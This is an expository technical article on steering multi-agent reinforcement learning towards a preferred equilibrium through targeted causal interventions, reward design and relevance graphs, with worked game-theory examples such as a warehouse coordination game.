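# Steering a learning agent towards a task goal and a second desired outcome by maximising a causal effect

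## Policies, interventions and the problem of several good solutions

There are often several ways to earn a high reward on a task, and the designer may want a particular one. For example, two delivery robots that share a corridor can avoid collisions by both keeping left or both keeping right, but perhaps only one of these habits leaves the fire door clear. If the reward depends only on collisions, it doesn't favour the habit the designer wants, and training may produce the other one.

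One response is to treat an agent's rule for choosing actions as an intervention in a causal model, and to choose that rule for its effect on both the task and the second outcome (the clear fire door). *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of this idea. Its method acts on one member of a team of learning agents, the targeted agent, so that the whole team settles on a solution with the extra property. The motivating example is a complicated traffic junction, where nobody can send specific instructions to every self-driving car, but somebody might tell one car to slow down or yield at the critical moment and let the others adjust.

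### A policy as an intervention

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring in more reward. Learning changes the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, by Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, describes a policy as a sequence of decision rules, each of which picks an action based on what the agent has seen and done so far. A rule may be deterministic or may attach probabilities to several actions. The task reward scores the primary job, and the secondary outcome is a further result the designer wants.

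A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The arrows never form a loop. Each node has a probability distribution over its values, given the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). The product of these distributions gives the probability of any combination of values for all the variables.

With such a graph, one can distinguish observing a variable from setting it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a job market in which workers are either hard-working or lazy and decide whether to go to university. Suppose that half of them are hard-working, and that all the hard-working ones and none of the lazy ones take a degree. An employer who sees a degree can then be certain that its holder works hard, so $P(\text{hard-working} \mid \text{degree}) = 1$. Now suppose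 that a government sends everybody to university. A degree then gives no information about temperament, and $P(\text{hard-working} \mid do(\text{degree})) = 0.5$. The $do$ operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks a value that somebody imposes from outside. In the graph, imposing it removes the arrow from temperament to education. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning on the "doing" side of this distinction, because an agent typically learns the effect of an action, such as braking hard, by taking it.

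Forcing a variable to one value is a hard intervention. A soft intervention replaces the variable's distribution with a new one, which can still depend on the old parents or can depend on different ones. Admitting workers to university by lottery would be an example. If $\mathcal{I}$ is the new distribution for a variable $Y$, the probability of a complete state becomes

$$P_{\mathcal{I}}(v_1,\dots,v_n) = \mathcal{I}(y \mid \mathrm{pa}^*_Y)\prod_{V \neq Y} P(v \mid \mathrm{pa}_V),$$

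where $\mathrm{pa}_V$ stands for the values of $V$'s parents and the asterisk allows for a changed set of parents. An agent that follows policy $\pi$ at a decision $D$ produces

$$P^{\pi}(v_1,\dots,v_n) = \pi(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D)\prod_{V \neq D} P(v \mid \mathrm{pa}_V).$$

The two expressions have the same form. Changing the policy replaces one factor, the rule that generates the action, and leaves the others unchanged, which is what a soft intervention does. Hammond and colleagues call such an intervention stochastic when the new rule randomises and conditional when it does not. This lets the designer examine how a policy affects any variable downstream of the action, such as the task reward or the state of the fire door.

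### Several agents in one graph

When there is more than one agent, the graph has to show which decisions and goals belong to each. A multi-agent influence diagram does this with three kinds of node, usually drawn as ovals for chance events, rectangles for decisions and diamonds for utilities, as in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011). Utilities are the payoffs that each agent tries to maximise. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses. In the job market, no arrow runs from the worker's temperament to the firm's hiring decision, because the firm's automated system observes only the degree. A decision node has no distribution until an agent supplies one by adopting a policy, which is also called a strategy in a game.

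An older way to represent such a game is a tree that branches at every move. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) write in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* that the diagrams are often more compact than trees and show aspects of a game's structure that trees hide. A large diagram can also often be split into smaller games, which sometimes exponentially reduces the computation needed. Trees remain better for some asymmetric problems.

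Hammond and colleagues (2023) point out that decisions in an influence diagram behave like interventions, but the arrows among the remaining variables need only represent statistical dependence. Their own models, called causal games, require every arrow to be causal. Liu and colleagues treat influence diagrams as a special class of causal diagram, so their argument also assumes that every arrow is causal. This matters for steering because, if an arrow in the designer's diagram represents only a correlation, a calculation of an intervention's effects downstream of that arrow can be wrong.

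Once every agent has a policy, the diagram determines each agent's expected utility. An agent's policy is a best response if no other policy would give it a higher expected utility, given the other agents' policies. When every agent's policy is a best response, the policies form a Nash equilibrium. A game can have several equilibria, and agents that learn by trial and error may settle in a poor one, where no agent can gain by changing its policy alone.

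### The warehouse game

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two logistics companies whose robots share a warehouse. Each company chooses either to organise its space efficiently (O) or to concentrate on moving items at speed (S), and its choice affects the other company's results. The game's influence diagram has two decision nodes and two utility nodes. Each utility node receives an arrow from both decisions, but no arrow connects the decisions because neither company sees the other's choice before making its own. Company A's payoff comes first in each cell.

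| | B chooses space (O) | B chooses speed (S) |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses space (O)** | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| **A chooses speed (S)** | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B chooses space, A earns 9 from space and 6 from speed. If B chooses speed, A earns 3 from space and 5 from speed. A therefore does best to match B, and because the table is symmetric, B does best to match A. This makes OO and SS equilibria, but not OS and SO, where either company would gain by switching.

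A third equilibrium involves chance. Let $q$ be the probability that B chooses space. A then expects

$$9q + 3(1-q) = 3 + 6q \quad\text{from space, and}\quad 6q + 5(1-q) = 5 + q \quad\text{from speed.}$$

A is willing to randomise only when its two choices have the same expected payoff, which happens when B chooses space with probability $q = 0.4$. By symmetry, A must also choose space with probability 0.4 to keep B indifferent. Each company then earns 5.4 on average. They reach OO in 16 per cent of plays and fail to match in 48 per cent. Liu and colleagues name only OO and SS as equilibria, but the mixed equilibrium follows from their payoffs.

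The value 0.4 is also a tipping point. A's expected payoff is higher from space if it expects B to choose space more often than that, and higher from speed if it expects B to do so less often. Two companies that each began by expecting the other to choose either option with equal probability would lean towards space, with an expected payoff of 6 against 5.5 for speed, so the game is fairly forgiving. They end up in SS if each has learned from early experience to expect the other to choose speed more than 60 per cent of the time. A company that then switches to space by itself sees its payoff drop from 5 to 3.

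In the warehouse game, both companies get a higher payoff from OO than from SS, so they and the designer prefer the same outcome, and the difficulty is coordinating on it. The general theory in Liu and colleagues' paper concerns a slightly different case, in which the candidate equilibria all achieve the same maximum on the task and differ only in the secondary outcome. The corridor with the fire door is closer to that case, but the warehouse game is still useful for showing how an intervention on one agent changes another's behaviour.

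### Whether the other agents can adapt

Suppose the companies are in SS, earning 5 each, and the designer makes A choose space. If B carries on as before, the result is OS, where A's earnings fall to 3, B's rise to 6, and the joint total drops from 10 to 9. If B chooses again in light of the change, it also picks space, and each company earns 9.

Hammond and colleagues call an intervention pre-policy when it comes before the agents fix their policies, so they can respond to it, and post-policy when it comes after, so they cannot. To calculate the effect of a pre-policy intervention, one makes the change and then solves the altered game. For a post-policy intervention, one solves the original game and then makes the change. In *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, Fox (2024) gives the example of a supply chain, where the effect of a disruption at one firm depends on whether the other firms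 know about it and how they adjust.

This distinction is unnecessary in standard causal models, which assume that each variable's mechanism is independent of the others, so that replacing one leaves the rest unchanged. Strategic agents violate this assumption because B considers A's decision rule when choosing its own. To represent this, Hammond and colleagues add a node to the graph for each decision rule, with arrows from whatever the agent considers when choosing it. The effect of an intervention can then travel from A's rule to B's rule, as well as from A's action to B's payoff.

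A softer intervention can achieve the same result in the warehouse. If the designer replaces A's rule with one that chooses space with probability 0.7, B expects 7.2 from space and 5.7 from speed. B therefore moves to space, and A averages 8.1. If the new rule chooses space with probability 0.3, B expects 4.8 from space and 5.3 from speed, so it stays with speed and A averages 4.4, less than the 5 it had before. An intervention below the tipping point thus lowers A's average without changing B's choice. An intervention above it can be temporary, because once B has switched, space is A's own best response, and the pair would stay in OO if the designer withdrew.

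The intervention's benefit also depends on which equilibrium the companies would otherwise have been in. Making A always choose space, with B free to adapt, raises A's payoff by 4 if that equilibrium was SS, by 3.6 if it was the mixed equilibrium, and by 0 if it was OO. To handle this, Hammond and colleagues check whether a claim holds in every equilibrium, while Liu and colleagues assign each equilibrium a probability and average over them to get a single number for the causal effect.

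Pre-policy interventions are visible to all the agents, and post-policy interventions are visible to none. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) extend the theory to interventions that only some agents see before they choose. They also use it to analyse commitment, where an agent gains an advantage by binding itself to a policy before the game begins. For example, A would not need a designer if it could credibly announce that it would always choose space.

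If B is still learning when A's behaviour changes, it finds out about the change through its own payoffs, so nobody has to announce it. If training is over and B's policy is frozen at speed, the same change to A is a post-policy intervention, and it produces the 3 and the 6. In their account of the game, Liu and colleagues say that the pair reaches OO assuming that B plays its best response to A or converges on space for some other reason.

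### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a stochastic intervention goes back to Pearl, and Liu and colleagues cite his book *Causality* for it. Ronald Howard and James Matheson separately developed influence diagrams as a tool for a single decision-maker. David Heckerman and Ross Shachter later proposed combining these diagrams with causal models. In 2003, Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended the diagrams to several agents and showed how to solve games with them. Their method relies partly on a relevance graph, which shows whose decision rule one must know before optimising another. Hammond and colleagues then gave the arrows a causal meaning and introduced pre-policy interventions to examine what would happen if some agents committed to a policy before the others chose theirs.

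In that work the game is known and the analyst reasons about it from outside. Liu and colleagues, who describe themselves as the first to use the idea for coordinating learning agents, turn it into a method of steering. They add a new input to the targeted agent's decision, rather than setting its action directly as the designer did in the examples above. They also train a rule that produces this input from the agent's observations and a signal for the secondary outcome. In the warehouse the input might make space look more valuable to A, and A would then choose space for itself. B follows because A's choice changes what B earns from each option. *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (2012) lists this pattern of influence as manipulation. Adding a variable is one of the four elementary operations into which Mishra and colleagues break down every intervention on a causal game. The others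 are fixing a variable, fixing the rule or distribution behind it, and removing it.

Hammond and colleagues use "pre-policy intervention" for any change that the other agents can respond to. Liu and colleagues renamed this a pre-strategy intervention, to fit the language of influence diagrams, and kept "pre-policy" as a noun for the trained rule that produces the new input.

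## Writing the task and the secondary outcome as one objective

To train the rule that steers the targeted agent, the designer must express the secondary outcome as a number that training can increase. If the outcome is a clear fire door, the designer could count the minutes for which the door is clear, subtract a point each time a robot stops in front of it, or check the door once at the end of the shift. Liu and colleagues score the outcome at every time step and call this score the intrinsic reward, to distinguish it from the extrinsic reward for the task. The intrinsic reward can measure closeness to a state, such as the distance to a chosen landmark, or compliance with a habit, such as a convention in a card game. Adding up each reward over an episode gives the intrinsic return and the extrinsic return.

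The choice of measure affects what the agent learns. One long blockage and sixty short ones can last the same total time, but if the designer counts stops, the short ones carry sixty times the penalty. The timing of the score matters too. One point per step can add up to 1,000 over a 1,000-step shift, whereas a single check at the end adds at most one.

### The sum

Liu and colleagues define the composite goal as a total utility,

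$$U_{tot} = U_{task} + U_{sec},$$

where $U_{task}$ is the utility of the task and $U_{sec}$ that of the secondary outcome. All the agents share $U_{task}$, but only the targeted agent receives $U_{sec}$. If $h$ is the targeted agent, the individual utilities are

$$U_h = U_{task} + U_{sec}, \qquad U_i = U_{task} \quad \text{for every other agent } i.$$

The designer therefore changes one agent's reward, and the other agents need no information about the secondary outcome. To guide the whole team instead, Liu and colleagues add $U_{sec}$ to every agent's utility.

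Suppose the two corridor robots share a task reward of 10 when they both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Keeping left leaves the fire door clear, so the designer adds 1 to robot A's utility when both keep left. A's utility is then 11 when both keep left and 10 when both keep right, which is the order the designer wants. But both habits are still equilibria, because a robot that switches sides alone loses the task reward. For example, if both are keeping right and A alone moves left, A's utility drops from 10 to 0. Liu and colleagues write that the team reaches the preferred equilibrium when each agent maximises its own utility, but in this game that also depends on the robots searching for a solution jointly or starting close to the left-hand habit. A reward for A's own choice of left, given regardless of what B does, would remove the right-hand equilibrium only if it exceeded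 10.

### The non-conflict condition

Liu and colleagues require that the secondary outcome not conflict with the task, meaning that the preferred equilibrium must be one of several that maximise $U_{task}$. The designer then gets the secondary outcome without giving up any task reward.

The paper's warehouse example does not meet the condition. The companies together earn 8 more when both choose space (OO) than when both choose speed (SS), so there is no tie for a secondary outcome to break. A designer might still want SS, perhaps because a hospital depends on fast deliveries, but the theory does not cover giving up earnings for a secondary outcome. If $U_{task}$ is the companies' joint earnings, the sum ranks SS above OO only when the designer values the fast deliveries at more than 8. The game is therefore not evidence that a secondary outcome can steer a team between equally good solutions.

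In *Estimation of Subsidiary Performance Metrics under Optimal Policies*, Li, Nassif and Luedtke give a statistical method for checking whether the condition holds for a single decision-maker. They use data on people's characteristics, a yes-or-no action such as giving a treatment, and two outcomes. They estimate the lowest and highest average of the secondary outcome among all the policies that are optimal for the primary one, and build a confidence interval that covers both ends. If the top of that range is lower than the designer wants, the designer will have to give up some of the primary outcome to get more of the secondary one.

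The difficulty is that a policy learned from data is usually only close to optimal, and a small shortfall on the primary outcome can go with a large one on the secondary. Chemotherapy can do this. If the drug makes no difference to a patient's chance of remission, treating that patient or not has no effect on the primary outcome, but it has a large effect on side effects. Li and colleagues' simpler method excludes such cases by assumption. Let $q(X)$ be the action's effect on the primary outcome for a person with characteristics $X$, and $s(X)$ its effect on the secondary outcome. The assumption is that, for some constants $C > 0$ and $\zeta > 2$,

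$$P\big(|s(X)| \ge C\,t\,|q(X)|\big) \le t^{-\zeta} \quad \text{for all } t > 1.$$

The inequality requires that the action rarely affects the secondary outcome far more than the primary one. It also implies that $q(X)$ is almost never zero, which rules out the ties that a designer would use to steer. The other method doesn't need this assumption, but the designer has to restrict how flexible the policies can be. The method first builds a set of candidate policies that very probably contains all the optimal ones, then computes an interval that is valid for the whole set.

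### Choosing the weight

A more general form of the sum is $U_{task} + w\,U_{sec}$, where the weight $w$ is the amount of task reward that one unit of the secondary outcome is worth. Liu and colleagues use $w = 1$, but the trade-off this sets depends on the units. If the designer measures the time the door stays clear in minutes instead of hours, the secondary term becomes sixty times larger.

For example, three options might have (task, secondary) values of (10, 0), (10, 1) and (8, 4). Their weighted scores are as follows.

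| Option | $w = 0$ | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 2/3$ | $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| (10, 1) | 10 | 10.5 | 10.67 | 11 |
| (8, 4) | 8 | 10 | 10.67 | 12 |

With no weight on the secondary outcome, the agent is indifferent between the first two options. Any weight $w$ between 0 and 2/3 makes (10, 1) the best option, so the secondary term only breaks the tie. When $w > 2/3$, the third option is best because $8 + 4w > 10 + w$. The agent then gives up 2 units of task reward for 3 more of the secondary outcome.

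The plain sum, with $w = 1$, gives the secondary outcome too much weight to protect the task, even though (10, 1) meets the non-conflict condition by having the secondary property and reaching the task maximum. For the sum to act as a tie-breaker, the designer must also know that no option like (8, 4) is available to the team, or must scale $U_{sec}$ down. The safe limit on $w$ is the smallest ratio of task loss to secondary gain among the options that do better on the secondary outcome than the best solution tied for the task maximum. Here (8, 4) is the only such option, so the limit is $(10-8)/(4-1) = 2/3$.

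When the agent can vary its behaviour continuously, there may be no positive weight that leaves the task reward intact. Suppose that a robot can swerve away from the door by a distance $x$, which reduces its task reward from $10$ to $10 - x^2$ and adds $x$ to the secondary outcome. If the secondary outcome has weight $w$, the robot maximises $10 - x^2 + wx$ by choosing $x = w/2$, which reduces the task reward by $w^2/4$. This loss is 1 for a weight of 2 and 0.01 for a weight of 0.2, and the designer can make it as small as they like by choosing a small enough positive weight.

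### Rewards that leave the best policies unchanged

There is a well-known way to add rewards with no such loss. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can speed up learning with extra rewards and leave the optimal policies exactly as they were, provided that the extra rewards have a particular form. The method, potential-based reward shaping, gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an additional

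$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over an episode of $T$ steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, apart from the first and the last:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the designer sets the final state's potential to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. This term depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's return from that state by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank.

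Suppose a robot passes through states with potentials 0, 2, 5 and 0, and rewards are not discounted. It receives rewards of 2, 3 and $-5$, which sum to zero. The early rewards indicate that it is heading the right way, long before the task reward arrives. If it turns round halfway and retraces its steps, it loses what it gained, so it can't accumulate reward by going back and forth, as it could with a flat bonus for each step towards the goal.

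For the same reason, shaping cannot favour one policy over another. If keeping left and keeping right earn equal task returns, their returns are still equal after shaping, whatever potentials the designer picks. To favour the clear door, the extra reward must add up to more under one habit than under the other, but a potential-based reward adds up to the same total under both when they start from the same state. Liu and colleagues' reward for closeness to a landmark is not potential-based, because an agent that spends longer near the landmark collects more.

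Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2011 that, in a game, potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. The agents may still learn to play a different equilibrium, because the extra rewards change what they try early on. A designer might therefore use shaping to make the left-hand habit more likely, but without any guarantee. Once the robots had settled on either habit, the shaping would give them no reason to prefer the other.

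### Constraints and priority orders

The designer can also maximise one outcome subject to a bound on the other, instead of weighing the two against each other. Suppose the options have task and secondary values of (10, 0), (10, 1) and (8, 4). Maximising the task value while requiring a secondary value of at least 1 gives (10, 1), and requiring at least 2 gives (8, 4). A bound is often easier to choose than a weight. For example, a safety officer may know how many minutes a fire door can be blocked but not how many extra deliveries would justify each minute.

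A constraint can also select an option that no weight would select. Suppose three options have task and secondary values of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), so their weighted scores are $10$, $10w$ and $4 + 4w$. The balanced option matches the first only if $w \ge 1.5$ and the second only if $w \le 2/3$, so it never has the highest score. If the designer instead requires a secondary value of at least 4 and maximises the task value, the balanced option is selected, because (10, 0) violates the constraint and (0, 10) has a task value of 0.

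That changes if the bound applies to an average and the agent may randomise. An agent that picks (10, 0) with probability 0.6 and (0, 10) with probability 0.4 gets (6, 4) on average. It meets the same bound as (4, 4) and scores 2 more on the task. But in 60% of runs it produces none of the secondary outcome, which could be acceptable for a sales target but not for a fire door. A designer who needs some of both outcomes every time has to impose the bound on each run. A weight doesn't help choose the mixture either. At $w = 1$, (10, 0), (0, 10) and every mixture of the two score 10, so maximising the sum doesn't favour 60:40 over any other split.

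Duke, Laber and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes*, are sceptical of constraints. They argue that choosing a bound amounts to implicitly choosing a composite outcome, and is just as hard to justify without strong clinical evidence for the bound. Their example is a trial of online HIV prevention for adolescent men who have sex with men, with three outcomes in order of importance: avoiding condomless sex with casual partners, getting tested for HIV, and confidence about using condoms. Minimising unsafe sex subject to bounds on the other two could favour a plan with some unsafe sex and high confidence over one with no unsafe sex and lower confidence, which no clinician would want.

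They propose a priority order instead. Under a strict order, the designer maximises the most important outcome and uses the next one only to break ties. This selects (10, 1) from the first set of options, and would do so however large the second value in (8, 4) was. A strict order is a problem in practice because exact ties are rare. An estimated difference of 0.001 in the first outcome would decide the choice, so the second would hardly ever affect it.

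Duke and colleagues therefore set a threshold for each outcome, below which a difference is clinically negligible. They keep every policy that comes within the threshold of the best achievable value on the first outcome. From these they keep the policies that come within the threshold of the best achievable value on the second outcome, and so on in order of importance. If some policies pass on every outcome, they choose the one that does best on the first. If none of the remaining policies passes on some outcome, they choose the one that does best on that outcome. They prove that any policy that does significantly better than the chosen one on one of the outcomes considered must do significantly worse on a more important one.

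Choosing the thresholds requires some of the same judgement as choosing a weight. Suppose that a secondary value must be within 0.5 of the best, which is 4. If the designer regards a task loss of 1 as negligible, (8, 4) drops out in the first round and the method picks (10, 1). If a loss of 2 is negligible, it picks (8, 4). Duke and colleagues acknowledge that the relative importance of the outcomes in the final policy isn't obvious, and they estimate from the policy which weighted sum it comes closest to maximising.

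### Learning a constrained policy from data

*Policy learning under constraint* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) presents PLUC, a method for learning a treatment policy with a limit on harm. It uses records of patients' characteristics, whether they were treated, how well they did on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether they had an adverse event. The policy gives each patient a probability of treatment. PLUC aims for the best average outcome while keeping the rate of adverse events no more than $\alpha$ above what it would be if nobody were treated. It assumes that treatment never lowers a patient's risk of an adverse event.

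PLUC turns the constraint back into a weighted penalty, but the user doesn't have to know the right weight in advance. In their simulations, Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues tried ten weights, each with five settings for how the policy converts an estimated benefit into a probability of treatment. They fitted these 50 candidates on two-thirds of the data and used the remaining third to estimate each one's benefit and harm. A candidate passed only if the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on its harm was within the limit. They chose the passing candidate with the highest lower bound on benefit, and if none passed, they recommended treating nobody. They did not adjust the bounds for the number of candidates, so the chance of choosing a policy that breaks the limit may be higher than 5 per cent.

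The main simulation had 3,000, 6,000 or 18,000 artificial patients, with 50 repetitions at each size. The policies were evaluated on a separate set of a million patients whose outcomes with and without treatment were both known. Without treatment, 25 per cent of patients had an adverse event, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the limit was 35 per cent. Treatment helped half of the patients. The formulas that generated the data imply that treating all of that half would add about 13.5 percentage points to the adverse event rate, which would put it over the limit.

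By the same formulas, a limit on the average rise in risk allows many more patients to be treated than a limit on each patient's rise, because untreated patients add nothing to the total and others can therefore take a larger risk. If a doctor treated only patients who would benefit and whose own risk would rise by at most 10 points, about 3 per cent would get the treatment.

As the samples grew, PLUC's policies moved closer to those the same procedure finds when given the true effects, and they stayed within the limit. A step that corrects for estimation bias raised the average benefit in the main scenario but made no noticeable difference in the others. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues also tried an earlier method, BR-O, at the smallest sample size. It failed to converge in 33 of 50 runs in the main scenario, in 26 where the effects changed abruptly between groups, and in 11 in a more realistic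 scenario. When it converged, it sometimes achieved a higher benefit by breaking the limit.

The comparison was not quite fair, because BR-O's developers designed it for randomised trials, and Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues attribute many of its failures to that mismatch. In a fourth scenario, adverse events were so rare that the limit made no difference. BR-O converged every time and did better than PLUC, which suggests that PLUC's way of handling the constraint reduces performance even when there is little harm to prevent.

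All three medical methods assume that a patient's response does not depend on the policy other patients are under. In a team, the other agents adapt, so whether a policy satisfies a bound can depend on when the designer checks. In the warehouse, if the designer requires joint earnings of at least 10, moving A from speed to space breaks the bound until B also moves to space.

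## Choosing which agent to act on

After defining the composite goal, the designer has to decide which agents to guide towards it. Liu and colleagues compare three arrangements. In direct interaction, nobody guides the agents, and each works out how to coordinate from what it observes. In global intervention, a central coordinator sends a signal to every agent and usually changes their rewards too. In targeted intervention, one agent receives the signal and the rest adapt to its behaviour.

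Direct interaction needs no communication with the agents, but it gives the designer no influence over which equilibrium they reach. A coordinator can tell both corridor robots to keep left, so neither has to learn this from the other. However, it must be able to communicate with every agent. At the traffic junction, cars have no universal communication protocol, and it is hard to verify that many simultaneous instructions are safe. The coordinator's goals for different agents can also conflict. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why guiding every agent did worse on the secondary outcome in their experiments. Guiding one agent needs only one communication channel and one extra reward, but it works only if the others respond to that agent in the right way.

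### Whose decision rule matters to whom

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) introduced the relevance graph, which helps predict these responses. In that paper, a decision $D$ relies on another decision $D'$ if changing only the rule at $D'$ can make an optimal rule for $D$ suboptimal. In the warehouse game, company A does best by matching company B, so A's decision relies on B's.

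In a large game it would take too long to compare payoffs under every possible rule. Koller and Milch's test, s-reachability, uses only the arrows in the influence diagram. To find out whether $D$ relies on $D'$:

1. Add an imaginary parent to $D'$, whose values are the possible decision rules for $D'$. A change in this parent represents a change of rule.
2. Treat $D$ and its parents as known. These are the action under consideration and everything the agent knows when it acts.
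3. Look for an active path from the imaginary parent to one of the agent's own utilities that $D$ can affect. If there is one, $D'$ is s-reachable from $D$.

A path can run along arrows in either direction, and it is active if information can pass from one end to the other. A variable on the path normally blocks it if the agent knows that variable's value. But a collider, which is a variable that two arrows on the path point into, blocks the path unless the agent knows its value or the value of something downstream of it. For example, a power cut and a blown bulb are unrelated, but once you know that the lamp is off, ruling out a power cut makes a blown bulb more likely.

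Koller and Milch demonstrate the test with two neighbours. Alice is thinking of building a patio, but a tree in Bob's garden blocks her view of the ocean. She can poison the tree. Bob can't tell whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick. He can pay a tree doctor to reduce the chance that it dies over the winter. When Alice then decides whether to build, she knows whether a doctor has come but can't see how healthy the tree is.

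Alice needs to know Bob's rule when she decides whether to poison the tree, because poison is less useful against a neighbour who always calls a doctor. In the graph, a path runs from the imaginary parent to Bob's decision, then to the tree's survival, then to Alice's view. Alice knows none of these variables when she decides, so the path is active and her decision relies on Bob's.

In the other direction, the path runs from Alice's poisoning decision through the tree's sickness to its survival, which Bob cares about. Bob observes the sickness, which blocks the path. A sick tree has the same chance of survival whatever rule Alice follows, so Bob can choose his rule without knowing hers.

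Bob's rule for calling the doctor is relevant to Alice's patio decision even though she already knows whether the doctor came. Both the rule and the tree's sickness affect whether Bob calls the doctor, so the call is a collider. Because Alice knows its value, the path from Bob's rule through the call to the sickness and on to the tree's survival is active. A visit is evidence that the tree may die if Bob only calls a doctor for sick trees, but not if he calls one every autumn.

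The poisoning decision also relies on the patio decision, since there is no point in killing the tree if Alice will never build. Bob's decision doesn't rely on the patio decision, because the patio has no effect on his utility. The patio decision doesn't rely on the rule for poisoning, because Alice remembers what she did. Liu and colleagues list poisoning as relevant to the patio, on the grounds that Alice must take into account whether she has poisoned the tree, but she needs to know only the action, not the rule that produced it. Koller and Milch prove that if an agent has perfect recall (it never forgets its actions or observations), its later decisions never rely on its earlier ones.

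The relevance graph has one node per decision. In Liu and colleagues' version, which this section follows, an arrow runs from the decision whose rule must be known to the decision that relies on it. Koller and Milch draw the arrows the other way round. In this game, arrows run from the doctor to both the patio and the poisoning, and from the patio to the poisoning. The arrows form no loop, so the game can be solved one decision at a time, starting with Bob's rule for calling the doctor, then Alice's rule for the patio, and then her rule for the poison. Liu and colleagues use the term "solvability" for whether a game can be solved in this way.

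The test is quick, because the time needed to draw the whole relevance graph grows only with the square of the number of nodes in the diagram. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) still uses it, for problems with a single decision-maker. But an arrow in the relevance graph only means that one decision may rely on another. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) states that the test finds every real dependence, and that each arrow it produces corresponds to a real dependence in at least one game with the same diagram. Suppose the warehouse companies earned 2 each instead of 5 when both chose speed. Space would then be A's better choice whatever B did, earning A 3 rather than 2 if B chose speed, and 9 rather than 6 otherwise. A would no longer need to know B's rule, but the diagram would be the same, so the relevance graph would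 still have an arrow from B to A.

### Cycles and how to deal with them

In the original warehouse game, each company's decision relies on the other's, so the relevance graph is a cycle and neither decision can be worked out first. Suppose A starts with space and B with speed, and both then switch at once to their best response to the other's last choice. A moves to speed and B to space. On the next round they swap back, and they continue this way without ever matching, averaging 4.5 each. If they take turns instead, they settle on speed if A moves first and on space if B does.

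Learning agents usually change their policies more gradually than this, but each one still has to adapt to partners that are also changing, a problem called non-stationarity. Liu and colleagues point out that when the relevance graph has a cycle, optimising each agent separately isn't guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, even if the whole game is known.

One remedy is to optimise all the decisions in a cycle together. Koller and Milch put decisions that rely on each other, directly or through a chain, into one group. The graph of these groups never has a cycle, so their algorithm can go through the groups in order, turning each one into a small game tree and solving it with standard software. They prove that the combined result is a Nash equilibrium if every agent has perfect recall. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* uses the same grouping and also exploits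 further structure inside each group.

Koller and Milch tested their algorithm on a game in which a road is being built from north to south and landowners on both sides choose what to build. Each owner sees what stands immediately to the north before choosing. Each cares about the neighbours to the north, to the south and across the road. Only owners who face each other form a cycle, so every group has two decisions. With four owners and three types of building, the standard table of strategies would have about $4.7 \times 10^{27}$ entries. The grouped algorithm solved a game with 34 owners in about an hour and 21 minutes.

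In reinforcement learning, the counterpart is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which agents learn together using shared information and then act separately. This deals with the cycle but doesn't choose between equilibria, so a designer who wants a particular equilibrium still has to steer the agents towards it. For example, the two warehouse companies form a single group, and a solver that returned "both choose speed" would be correct.

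The other remedy is to remove the cycle by changing the arrangement. If B could see A's choice before making its own, B would no longer need to know A's rule. A would know that B would match its choice, so it would choose space and earn 9 instead of 5. Seeing the other agent's choice isn't always enough, though. In a card game that Koller and Milch describe, one player sees a card and bets, and the other sees only the bet. The second player still needs to know the first one's rule to tell what a bet implies about the card. Hints between teammates in Hanabi, one of Liu and colleagues' test games, raise the same problem because a hint's meaning depends on the convention behind it.

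### Does targeting one agent remove the cycle?

Liu and colleagues state that the relevance graph has a cycle under direct interaction but not under global or targeted intervention. They conclude that agents learning separately should do better under either kind of intervention.

The diagrams suggest why the cycle would disappear. The targeted agent has a decision $D_h$ and a utility $U_h$, and another agent has a decision $D_a$. Under direct interaction, $D_a$ affects a signal $Z$, a pattern of behaviour that guides the targeted agent, and $Z$ affects $U_h$. The targeted agent therefore relies on the other agent. Under targeted intervention, the designer supplies $Z$ from outside, which breaks the path from $D_a$ through $Z$ to $U_h$. The targeted agent then no longer relies on the other agent, though the other agent still relies on it.

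This argument works only if $Z$ was the only route, but the targeted agent still receives $U_{task}$, and the team reward behind it depends on everyone's actions. If the agents move at the same time, s-reachability shows that the cycle remains. The test adds an imaginary parent to $D_a$ and treats everything the targeted agent knows, including its new input, as known. The path from $D_a$ to the task reward, and so to $U_h$, contains none of these known variables, so it is active. The new input gives the targeted agent more information, but the other agent's action still affects the reward they share.

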